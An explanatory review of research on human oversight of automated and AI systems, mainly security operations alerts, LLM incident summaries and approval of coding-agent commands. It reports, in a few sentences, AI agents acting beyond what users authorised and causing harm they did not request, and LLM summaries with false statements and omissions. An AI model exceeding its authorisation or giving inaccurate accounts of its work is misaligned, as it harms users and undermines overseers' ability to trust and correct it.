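In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. To test this, they asked people to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the suggested path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

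The highlighted path reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions in large mazes, where following a line was much quicker than searching for the exit, but not in small or medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily. When the researchers wrote the path out as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. The list contained the same information, but people had to trace the path through the maze themselves.

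People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people tried this version, and the colour made it almost explicit that the suggestion was wrong.

These experiments support the idea that explanations help when they make checking take much less effort than doing the task. They do not show that difficult explanations make people accept more wrong answers, since the written directions had no such effect. The evidence for that harm comes mainly from Bansal and colleagues' experiments with beer reviews and logic questions.

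Mistakes were also easier to see in the mazes than in most real explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed the wrong paths so that the mistake always showed as a line crossing a wall, which anyone can see. An LLM can produce a plausible argument for a wrong answer without any visible flaw.

For security alerts, the nearest equivalent to the highlighted path would be an explanation that quotes the relevant log entries and links to the originals. If a tool closes an alert because it attributes the activity to a scheduled backup, the analyst could compare the time of the activity with the backup schedule in a few seconds. This check would expose a false statement, but not an omission. For example, if the tool overlooked a login from an unknown address, its conclusion could be wrong even if every log entry it quoted was accurate.

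### Incident summaries at Google

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) describes a study conducted at Google between July and December 2024. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the investigation records from 50 real incidents in 2022 and 2023, and it produced a short summary of each. Google's analysts had already written their own summaries when they closed the cases. Security analysts found both false statements and omissions in Gemini's summaries.

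In the first comparison, 15 analysts read the records and chose the better of the two summaries without being told which was which. Fifteen analysts, 14 of whom had taken part in the first comparison, then edited or rewrote Gemini's drafts for incidents they had not yet seen. Two colleagues who had not taken part compared the results with the original human summaries.

| Compared with the original human summary | Analysts judging | Comparisons | Preferred human | Preferred other version | About the same |
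|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's summary, unedited | 15 | 211 | 128 (61%) | 83 (39%) | not an option |
| Gemini's draft, edited by an analyst | 2 | 150 | 17 (11%) | 116 (77%) | 17 (11%) |

Analysts cited factual errors in Gemini's summary in 89 of the 211 comparisons (42%) and missing details in 73 (35%). Several analysts judged each of the 50 incidents, so these percentages are shares of comparisons, not of summaries. In 87 comparisons (41%), analysts credited Gemini's summary with relevant details, many of which the human version lacked. But they cited factual errors in the human version in only nine comparisons (4%).

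Some of the errors could have misled a reader about how serious an incident was. One of Gemini's summaries implied that malware had been blocked before it ran, when its first stage had run. Another left out the finding that there was no evidence anyone had used an exposed key. Analysts complained that Gemini's summaries were hard to read in only five comparisons (2%), so a reader could not have relied on poor writing to spot the ones with errors.

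Gemini 1.5 Flash is several generations old, and newer models would probably make fewer of these errors, so the study is better evidence of how analysts handle a flawed draft than of how often current models are wrong.

The 77% preference for edited drafts is promising, but the comparison may have favoured them. Analysts had written the original summaries during their ordinary work, perhaps in a hurry, while the editors had instructions listing what a good summary should contain. Analysts in the study also wrote 67 summaries from scratch under the same instructions. Comparing the edited drafts with those would have been a fairer test of what the AI draft contributed.

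Length may also have influenced the two judges, since the median edited draft had 345 characters and the median original had 264. The extra text often contained useful details, but readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study were more confident in longer explanations even when the length did not help them judge the answer. The judges' preferences don't measure how many factual errors remained after editing.

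The editors reported making at least a few factual corrections to 44 of 75 drafts (59%). They found editing easier than writing from scratch for 36 drafts and harder for 13. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference was not statistically significant. One analyst said that when the AI "makes things up", checking and correcting the draft takes longer than writing a new one.

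Kramer and colleagues warn that tired analysts may let errors through, although they did not test this. Better models would make errors rarer, but editors would then have less reason to look for them.

Writing a summary can also help an analyst check her investigation. One analyst valued the task because "it forces me to zoom out of the details of a case" and confirm that every lead has been followed. An analyst who only edits a finished draft may miss a gap in her investigation that she would have noticed while writing the summary herself.

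## Records from working systems: alerts, exclusions and approval clicks

Logs from working systems can cover years, while experiments on reviewers last minutes or hours. The logs record how much work reaches reviewers and what they click, but rarely whether a decision was right or how tired the reviewer was.

### Alerts at a supercomputing centre

The base rate of 0.01% that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite comes from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility at the University of Illinois. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network-monitoring tool raised between 2018 and 2022.

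Yang and colleagues report 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, but these are averages for two periods, not counts from the quietest and busiest days. The tool raised about 134,700 alerts a day from April 2018 to August 2020. It raised about 25,000 a day from December 2020 to July 2022, after the SOC had tuned its rules to produce fewer alerts. The 0.01% figure applies only to this later period, for which the researchers sorted 14.4 million alerts by cause.

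| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The 1,114 alerts in the top row came from three attacks, and a single break-in produced 1,101 of them. Without that break-in, about one alert in 1.1 million would have belonged to a successful attack, instead of one in 13,000. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to what an analyst sees. She may see no alerts from a successful attack for months, and then a thousand from one compromised machine in a few hours. She also has little chance to learn what a successful attack looks like, because there were only three in 19 months.

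The base rate also depends on whether failed attempts count as real problems. If they do, more than a quarter of the alerts were real. But Yang and colleagues identified these attempts from the centre's automatic blocking system, which had already dealt with them, so analysts had nothing left to decide.

Automatic blocking handled 45% of all alerts in the later period, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. Spending one minute on each would take about 230 hours a day, but nine people working eight-hour days have only 72 hours between them. Even a well-rested team could not have examined most of these alerts one by one.

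Many of the benign triggers needed no security judgement. More than 2.5 million were notices that the monitoring tool had failed to log something, and another 2.7 million came from outside companies testing the centre's defences with its agreement. Other harmless activity was hard to recognise. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, turned out to be an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system.

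Reading every alert carefully would not have revealed every attack. The network alerts revealed seven of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Account holders reported two, and other people or tools found the remaining two.

Yang and colleagues also studied the centre's reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002. Among those with known times, more began outside working hours than during them, but the SOC discovered most during working hours, especially between 8 and 10 in the morning. This pattern could reflect sleepiness among night staff or, as Yang and colleagues point out, the smaller number of people available at night.

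The timing of the largest break-in is just as hard to interpret. The intruder found an open database at 3:42 a.m. one day in November 2021, and the first alert arrived two minutes later. An analyst recognised the attack and cut off the machine at 7:11. By then the machine had triggered 1,100 alerts, while the average machine triggered 0.14 in four hours. The timestamps don't show whether anyone had looked at the queue before 7:11.

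Other centres may see quite different proportions. This one runs an open research network that legitimate users connect to from all over the world, and the data exclude alerts from security software on individual machines.

### From noise to standing exclusions

When harmless alerts keep arriving, someone may add an exclusion, as the maintainer of the Defender rule did. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, the public collection that contains that rule, to find out what happens to exclusions after they are added. Organisations that use the collection inherit its exclusions.

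The researchers' software compared each version of a rule with the next. It counted an added exclusion when the new version had more conditions for suppressing alerts but did not broaden what the rule detects. Across 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began and 37 ended up wider.

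Adding an exclusion can be easy. In 503 cases, the maintainer only added an item to an existing list. The maintainers' notes suggest that noise prompted many additions. Among the notes that the researchers could match to a change, about 31% of those about added exclusions contained terms such as "false positive" or "noisy", compared with 3% of those about revisions that neither added nor removed an exclusion.

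To estimate how long exclusions last, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran had to allow for those that were too recent to have lasted three years. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies the shares that survive successive intervals:

S(t) = (1 − d₁ ÷ n₁) × (1 − d₂ ÷ n₂) × …

S(t) is the estimated share of exclusions still in place after time t. For each interval, n is the number of exclusions still under observation and d is the number that maintainers withdraw. Suppose maintainers withdraw 10 of 100 exclusions in the first year. Of the remaining 90, 40 are only a year old, so they have no second-year data. Maintainers withdraw 2 of the other 50 in their second year. The estimated share still in place after two years is 0.90 × (48 ÷ 50), or 86.4%.

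By this method, 89.9% of the exclusions in SigmaHQ were still in place after one year and 86.7% after three. About half of those that were removed were removed within six months of being added.

One rule flags programs that load a Windows component used for backup snapshots. It has gained 27 exclusions, and 24 of them remain. Maintainers rewrote the other three in a slightly different form. In October 2022, the rule gained an exclusion for everything in the Program Files folders, where most Windows applications are installed. According to a comment, each organisation should replace the folders with the particular programs it uses. Three and a half years later, the public rule still excluded the whole folders.

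Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because people usually review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion removes the alerts that would have prompted a review. This explanation fits the pattern of early withdrawals, but they did not test it. Many exclusions may also last because they are still right, since a backup program that caused false alerts in 2022 may still be running.

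Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined whether maintainers withdraw exclusions sooner when a rule is the collection's only defence against a particular attack technique, as they might if they reviewed exclusions by risk. The study found no significant difference and concluded that risk plays no part in which exclusions people revisit. However, maintainers had withdrawn only eight of the 71 exclusions for such rules (11%), compared with 175 of 1,268 for other rules (14%). Eight withdrawals are too few to rule out a difference in either direction.

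The software also made mistakes. One of the researchers checked a sample of 120 revisions by hand and could not classify 27 of them. Among the other 93, the software had counted 58 as added exclusions, and 48 of those were genuine. At that rate, about 1,360 of the 1,642 additions would be genuine, still more than four for every withdrawal.

The study estimates how long exclusions stay in place, and a bad one added by a tired maintainer will probably remain long after she has rested. The study does not measure fatigue, however. SigmaHQ's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations, and nobody recorded how busy or tired they were.

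### What users let an AI agent do

Programmers who supervise AI agents also make standing decisions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

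The approval rate of 97% is higher than the 93% in an earlier post by Anthropic. One might expect the rate to fall as users write more rules for routine commands, because the remaining prompts should become less routine on average. The two figures may cover different users or versions of the product, so the apparent rise is only weak evidence of growing approval fatigue.

### The planted command

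An approval rate cannot show how many bad requests users let through unless researchers know which requests are bad. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command, only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) blocked it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The table combines the two results, using Anthropic's figures for the cases where the testers and the check disagreed.

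| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers added very little to the automated check. They blocked about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If a block from either had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), six more than the check alone. Perhaps some commands looked less dangerous to both.

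Testers blocked the planted command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. This fall could reflect differences between the testers as well as habituation or time on task. Anthropic does not say that it chose the command's position at random. If it didn't, the testers who met the command late may have been mainly those who clicked through prompts quickly from the start. An experimenter could rule this out by randomly assigning each tester's command to an early or late prompt and counting the testers who stopped before reaching it.

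The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but had no project of their own to lose. Programmers may therefore approve dangerous commands less often in their own work than the low rate of 13.6% suggests. The fall over the session is harder to explain this way, since the stakes did not change.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the automated check blocked harmless commands. Without that figure, 89% is hard to interpret, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The missing figure also makes it unclear why the testers did so badly. If they blocked 3% of harmless commands, as users do with prompts in general, their sensitivity (d') would be about 0.8, meaning they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they blocked only 0.1%, d' would be about 2.0, and much of the problem would be that they were unwilling to stop anything.

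Anthropic found that an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic said the check does not replace careful human review where mistakes could damage important systems. The experiment with paid testers doesn't contradict this, because few testers seem to have reviewed the commands carefully.

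Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade each one for harm. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but users had chosen their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more minor incidents among sessions with the automated check, the share with serious harm would be lower even if the check prevented nothing.

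Anthropic's figures are the most direct evidence available on approval fatigue with AI agents. But Anthropic has an interest in the result, so an outside group would need to repeat the experiment before anyone could treat 13.6% as a general estimate of human performance.

### What analysts ask a language model

When an analyst asks a chatbot about an alert, the chatbot's influence on her decision is harder to trace than her approval of an agent's command. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months, from May 2023 to March 2024.

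In most queries, analysts asked for help interpreting technical data, such as an unfamiliar command, or wording a message. A common form was "What is this … doing", followed by the item. Exchanges usually lasted one to three turns. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and kept the important decisions for themselves. CSIRO, the Australian research agency, likewise reports that analysts preferred evidence and context that supported their own decisions.

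The analysts had little choice but to make decisions about customers' alerts themselves. GPT-4 was not connected to the SOC's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential information, so it could not see the customers' data.

An explanation can also influence an analyst's decision without giving a verdict. Suppose GPT-4 mistakenly describes a malicious command as routine maintenance, and the analyst closes the alert. The log would contain her question and the wrong explanation, but not that she closed the alert. Singh and colleagues did not assess how accurate the answers were, so their data show what analysts wanted from the model but not whether they relied on it too much.

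The analysts had also volunteered, and a few of them sent a large share of the queries. Use grew over the ten months, mainly because some analysts began using the model regularly. The log contains little information about colleagues who tried the model once and stopped, or never tried it. A newer tool that reads the alert itself and proposes a verdict would give analysts many more chances to defer to it. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data and the analysts' own accounts of their experience, which might show how their habits changed.

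### Unaided detection after AI arrives

Reviewers who regularly work with a machine may get worse at noticing problems without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches video of the bowel for growths. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the results. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies before the change (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

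The colonoscopies were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and according to the review, the season, a longer-term trend or a change in the patients could explain the drop. For example, once AI was available, doctors might have used it more for patients likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in the unaided group. Detection remained lower after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for differences that had been recorded.

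Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
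|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI system. Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly from the first phase to the last, which is evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, though a modest loss remains possible. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, and that group's patients were older than in the first phase and so more likely to have growths.

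Both studies may be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors' unaided work while the same doctors were using AI for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues measured it after doctors had stopped using AI, and suggest that AI may cause a decline that fades once doctors work without it. They cite research by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on. A doctor might carry that habit into an unaided examination the same afternoon and lose it some weeks later.

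The Polish study is the closer comparison for an analyst whose AI tool breaks down mid-shift, because she would have been relying on the tool until then. But it has the weaker design of the two studies. Researchers could settle the question by giving AI to a randomly chosen half of a group of doctors and comparing the two halves' unaided work during the same months.

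## Interviews and surveys of security analysts

Researchers can see from logs which alerts analysts closed, but they have to ask analysts why. Although analysts can't say how many attacks they missed, they report in interviews that they discount alarms that come without an explanation, escalate doubtful cases to be safe, and would rather give an AI tool their report writing than their judgements about attacks.

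### What counts as a false positive

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners, then interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often report a security event when none has happened. Only five agreed that their tools often miss events, and nine were neutral, perhaps because analysts rarely learn what a tool missed.

One interviewee gave two examples that show why "false positive" is too broad a term. One rule looks for the words "drop table", a database command that an intruder could use to delete data. It fires whenever one customer, a retailer, sells a product called a drop table, and these are false alarms in the strict sense. Another rule looks for outdated versions of the software Java. Its alarms are always correct, but most are benign triggers because many companies knowingly keep old versions. A more precise rule would fix the first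 problem, but the Java alarms will continue until the companies update Java or someone adds an exclusion.

Alahmadi and colleagues combined accounts from two centres to conclude that the 99% of alarms reported as false positives were mostly benign triggers. A lead analyst at one centre gave the 99% figure, and an incident responder at the other gave the clearest statement that most alarms are benign triggers. The conclusion is plausible, but nobody sorted the first centre's alarms to check.

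Analysts often need information that only other people have to recognise a benign trigger, so even a well-rested analyst can misjudge one. One team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic and asked the networking team, who sat next to them but knew nothing about it. The cause was a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the SOC. Another analyst learned to look up customers' working hours after finding that a network was silent on a Friday because it was the customer's normal day off.

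The interviewees said they had little respect for alarms that came without a reason. One said that when a tool gave only a vague description, he couldn't confirm whether anything bad had happened. Interviewees had more confidence in alarms from rules they had written themselves for a particular customer. Those rules may be better, but people also tend to trust their own work, and the interviews contain no accuracy figures for either kind of alarm.

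### Conflict between managers and analysts

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed eight analysts and ten managers from six industries. Fifteen of the 18 said false positives were not a major problem. According to the paper's introduction, nobody considered them one, but according to its results, one analyst and two managers did. The most common complaint, from 71% of analysts and 60% of managers, was that SOC staff could not see everything on the network they were defending.

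These results are compatible with Alahmadi and colleagues' findings. False positives can be frequent without being anyone's main worry, and all of Kokulu and colleagues' participants said they adjusted their systems to reduce them. Thirteen of those 18 participants worked for the organisation they defended, while about half of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees served outside customers, whose systems are probably harder to tune. Kokulu and colleagues' participants also named poor visibility as one cause of false positives, so the two complaints are related.

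There may be a problem even when few people complain about false positives. One manager said he could eliminate every false positive but would then miss some real attacks. People may also stop mentioning a nuisance once they are used to it, so some analysts who say false alarms are no problem could have become used to them.

Managers and analysts disagreed most about the four problems in the table, which gives the share of each group that reported them.

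| Problem | Analysts | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Too little automation | 33% | 78% |
| Poor measures of performance | 50% | 10% |
| Slow response | 20% | 50% |
| Malfunctioning tools | 38% | 67% |

The groups were so small that one analyst's answer could change a figure by 12.5 percentage points or more, but the comments suggest that the disagreement over automation was real. One manager's centre had time limits for dealing with attacks, from 30 minutes for the most urgent to 48 hours for the least urgent, and met them 87% of the time. The manager wanted more automation to raise that figure. An analyst complained that managers cared more about automation than about the work and did not realise that quality was falling.

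A time limit rewards quick decisions, whether or not they are right. Kokulu and colleagues conclude that incident counts and average response times do not measure a SOC's success, because incidents differ so much in severity. Some SOCs also judge analysts by how many cases they close, so every extra check lowers an analyst's score.

### Delegating work to language models

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. Seven were analysts, and the others were engineers, managers and red teamers, who attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses. All had used LLMs. Each listed possible uses for LLMs in a SOC, rated their impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against it.

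Participants thought LLMs were most useful and feasible for writing reports and summarising news about threats. Most wanted help with security decisions but did not want the model to make them. An analyst who had tried an LLM for sorting alerts found it too generic for his customers' systems. A manager said one model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because it had no information about the backup schedule. These alerts were benign triggers, and human analysts often lack the same local knowledge.

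Some organisations had gone further. The head of security at one large company had deployed an LLM application to handle alerts about a user logging in from two distant places within a short time, the same kind of alert that Layman and Roden gave their volunteers. One analyst favoured automatic responses, reasoning that acting late is riskier than acting wrongly and that an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. But managers generally stressed the value of automation, while analysts stressed the need to verify by hand, much as in Kokulu and colleagues' interviews.

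LLMs may also reduce escalation. At one company, junior staff can ask an LLM-based knowledge tool their questions, and an engineer welcomed this because it left senior staff more time for important work. But when a junior analyst asks the tool instead of a senior colleague, the colleague doesn't learn what she is looking at and loses a chance to notice if the alert is serious.

### Why analysts accept too much

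Thurner and colleagues asked participants to rate five risks of LLMs: invented information, bias, declining performance over time, over-reliance and leaks of sensitive data. In almost all interviews, participants rated over-reliance highest, mainly because it could lead analysts to miss attacks. The researchers chose the five risks and left out attacks on the LLM, which many participants raised unprompted. The ratings therefore don't show whether participants feared over-reliance more than those attacks.

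Participants blamed over-reliance mostly on people, not on the technology. The table lists the causes they gave.

| Cause | Participants' explanation |
|---|---|
| Inexperience | Analysts with less knowledge trust suggestions more than senior analysts do |
| Familiarity | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently |
| Habit | As trust grows, people gradually stop questioning the output |
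| Time pressure | Accepting an answer is a shortcut when there is too much work |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted people have less capacity to evaluate an answer |
| Persuasive presentation | A wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation |
| Reduced accountability | People feel less responsible for a decision they share with an AI system |

The experiments on machine advice support some of these causes better than others. People followed wrong advice that looked plausible, and expertise did not reliably protect them. But there was no sign that time pressure made them follow wrong advice more often, and none of the experiments compared rested and tired reviewers.

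One manager predicted how people might stop reviewing LLM output. They see that the LLM works well in daily life, start using it for security, and one day "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" They skip it again and again until the LLM is making decisions, though nobody chose to let it. A few participants admitted that they did not always verify LLM output themselves. Thurner and colleagues do not report how many people named each cause, so the table can't show which causes matter most.

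The paper's title comes from a participant who said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Thurner and colleagues conclude that practitioners worry less about false alarms and more about missed attacks as they delegate more to LLMs. They compared their interviews with earlier studies of conventional tools rather than interviewing the same people before and after. They also asked specifically about the risks of LLMs, so the change in worry could partly reflect a change in the questions.

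Most participants wanted LLMs to err on the side of raising alarms and leave the final decision to people. This would also send more harmless alerts to analysts, and participants had blamed analysts' fatigue and lack of time for over-reliance.

### Disagreement about explanations

Many participants wanted an LLM to give its reasoning and sources so they could check its answer. Others doubted this would help. One analyst warned that citations are not always reliable, and an engineer pointed out that an LLM can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. Both views fit the experiments, in which explanations helped mainly when they made checking much easier.

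Few participants had tried the safeguards they recommended. Almost all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a model relevant documents to base its answer on, but only one reported using it, so their confidence in it came mostly from expecting it to work. Having a person review the output was more common in practice, but this depends on the reviewer staying attentive, and participants feared that attention would fade.

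### Careful and routine attention

Analysts may also manage their attention deliberately. Soliman, Mikkelesen and Seljåsen interviewed 12 analysts from five SOCs for *Security Operations Centers and the Battle between Mindfulness and Mindlessness* (2025). They found that the analysts alternated between careful and routine work to cope with the demands of the job, which the researchers call "mindful balancing".

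*Mindful balancing*, a thesis from the University of Agder in Norway that appears to draw on the same interviews, explains the behaviour as a way of saving mental energy. It treats careful attention as a resource that can run out, which analysts preserve by handling some alerts by routine. Those who fail to balance careful attention with routine end up handling everything by routine.

For example, an analyst might glance at the fortieth alert about a Defender upgrade and save her effort for an unfamiliar login. If she chooses well, she could find more attacks than by giving every alert equal attention. But she would also only glance at an alert caused by an intruder whose activity resembles the upgrade.

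The interviews can't establish that attention runs out. An analyst with plenty of energy but too little time would also skim the alerts that are usually harmless, and experiments on vigilance do not favour the depletion theory. The difference matters to managers because a break would restore a depleted analyst but would not give a busy one more time for each alert.

### Burnout and fieldwork

Burnout is a lasting state of exhaustion and detachment from work that follows prolonged stress. Unlike ordinary sleepiness, it doesn't go away after a good night's rest. Much of the early research on burnout in security operations centers (SOCs) came from ethnography, in which researchers spend long periods working alongside the people they study.

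Sundaramurthy and colleagues described the beginnings of this work in *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers* (2014), based on students' fieldwork at two corporate SOCs and one university SOC. They chose fieldwork because SOC staff rarely write down what they know and instead pass it on to one another. In 2015 the group published a model of burnout that, according to Alahmadi and colleagues, focuses on management problems such as how centres assess their analysts. Other researchers whose work Thurner and colleagues review also attribute burnout to workload, too little support from managers and the number of false positives.

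If management is part of the cause, reducing the number of alerts will not be enough to prevent burnout. The effect of burnout on detection is less clear. To find out, researchers would have to compare how analysts with and without burnout judge alerts whose correct answers are known.

In fieldwork, researchers don't depend entirely on what people say about themselves. For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues placed two doctoral students in a multinational company's SOC for six months. The analysts worked remotely, so the students observed them through video meetings, shared screens and text messages. The students also did some of the analysts' tasks. They found a lot of repetitive work and information scattered across many systems.

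The students then built LLM tools with the analysts, including one that helps write database queries. The analysts were sceptical at first but kept using the tools after several rounds of changes. Hahn and colleagues attribute this to having developed the tools together. However, the researchers were evaluating tools they had helped build, and regular use does not show that analysts relied on the output the right amount. An analyst who trusts a tool because she helped design it might check it less.

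### Time spent checking AI output

ISC2's *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026) reports a survey of 856 security professionals who use AI in their jobs. ISC2 is a membership organisation that certifies security professionals, and the respondents worked across the field, not only in SOCs. Over the past year, 63% had spent more time reviewing or validating AI output, and 65% more time deciding when to trust or act on it.

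Spending more time on checking does not necessarily mean checking more carefully. Suppose an analyst used to spend an hour a day checking 20 AI outputs, or three minutes on each. If she now spends 90 minutes a day checking 60 outputs, she has only a minute and a half for each.

AI had reduced work-related stress for 48% of respondents and increased it for 32%. Among those whose stress had increased, 74% had spent more time checking AI output, compared with 57% of those whose stress had fallen. Checking may be stressful, or people who already feel under pressure may check more. Unreliable tools could also cause both the stress and the extra checking.

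Overall, 24% of respondents said their organisation often or very often expected them to act on AI output without fully understanding how the system had produced it. The share was 34% among those whose stress had increased and 23% among those whose stress had fallen. If these figures count the same answers, they imply that only about 10% of people with unchanged stress faced this expectation. The expectation would then be more common among people whose stress had fallen than among those whose stress was unchanged, which would be odd if it simply caused stress. Perhaps people who use AI more are more likely to report both the expectation and a change in stress, in either direction.

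Half of the respondents said their organisation holds the human decision-maker accountable when an action recommended by AI turns out badly. Participants in Thurner and colleagues' study said people feel less responsible when they share a decision with an AI system. An analyst could therefore check less because she feels less responsible, and still take the blame for a bad result.

In its press release, ISC2 (2026) says that 89% of respondents had experienced AI recommendations that led to incorrect outcomes. The figure counts everyone who, when asked about accountability, did not answer that they had yet to encounter such a case. Some of them may have been describing their employer's policy rather than their own experience, so the true share could be lower.

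### The limits of self-report

Analysts' estimates of how many alerts matter vary widely. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, one respondent said one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200 were legitimate. Their networks may have differed that much, or they may have defined a real alert differently, for example by counting or excluding failed attacks.

People may also present themselves as more careful than they are. Thurner and colleagues warn that participants may have concealed unauthorised use of LLMs or exaggerated how thoroughly they check the output. Alahmadi and colleagues reached analysts through senior staff, and some organisations asked to see the survey questions first. One organisation had the researchers interview several people at once. Analysts have good reason under these conditions not to mention alerts they closed without reading.

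Even an honest analyst may be wrong about the causes of her own behaviour. If she reads fewer alerts properly at the end of a shift, she may blame tiredness when she has actually become habituated to a noisy rule. Interviews are more reliable about things analysts know directly, such as what their manager measures or whether a tool shows its evidence.

Security companies also survey analysts about alert fatigue. These surveys have the same weaknesses, and the companies have a commercial motive. Security Magazine's *Three quarters of security analysts suffer from FOMI* (2021) describes a survey of 350 analysts and managers published by the security company FireEye. FOMI stands for "fear of missing incidents". The survey linked alert fatigue to ignored alerts and greater stress, and asked which tasks analysts would most like to automate. Triolo, FireEye's head of customer success, and Slack,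 a director at the monitoring service Mandiant Managed Defense, presented the results in *Fear of Missing Incidents*.

A company that sells monitoring tools and services benefits when customers believe their analysts can't cope. The answers may still be honest, but the company has an interest in which questions go into the survey and which results it publicises. "Ignored" is also ambiguous. It could describe an alert that the analyst should have read, one that she sensibly left until last, or one that software had already dealt with. At the supercomputing centre in Illinois, even a well-rested team would have had to leave most alerts unread.

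## Studies of teams: when people speak up or stay silent

An analyst who notices a problem may keep it to herself, and the team's records will then look as though nothing happened. Much of the research on this choice comes from hospitals, where a nurse who spots a wrong dose has to decide whether to tell anyone.

### Why better-led units had more errors

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected hospital units with good leaders and good working relationships to have fewer drug errors. The paper opens with a heart surgery patient who should have been receiving the blood thinner heparin, but a bag of another drug, lidocaine, was hanging in its place. An evening nurse found the mistake more than 24 hours after the patient arrived. By then, at least six health professionals had shared responsibility for the patient's care.

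The study covered eight units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They counted preventable drug injuries and mistakes that could have caused an injury, and found between 2.3 and 23.7 per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson also surveyed staff about their unit, and 159 of 289 people responded.

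Units whose staff gave their nurse manager better ratings had more detected errors. The correlation between the rate of detected errors and ratings of the manager's coaching was 0.74, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Edmondson concluded that the number of detected errors depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them.

Suppose staff in one unit make 20 errors and report 80% of them, while staff in another make 30 and report 20%. The first unit's record shows 16 errors and the second's shows six. A manager who compared the records would praise the second unit, even though it made more errors.

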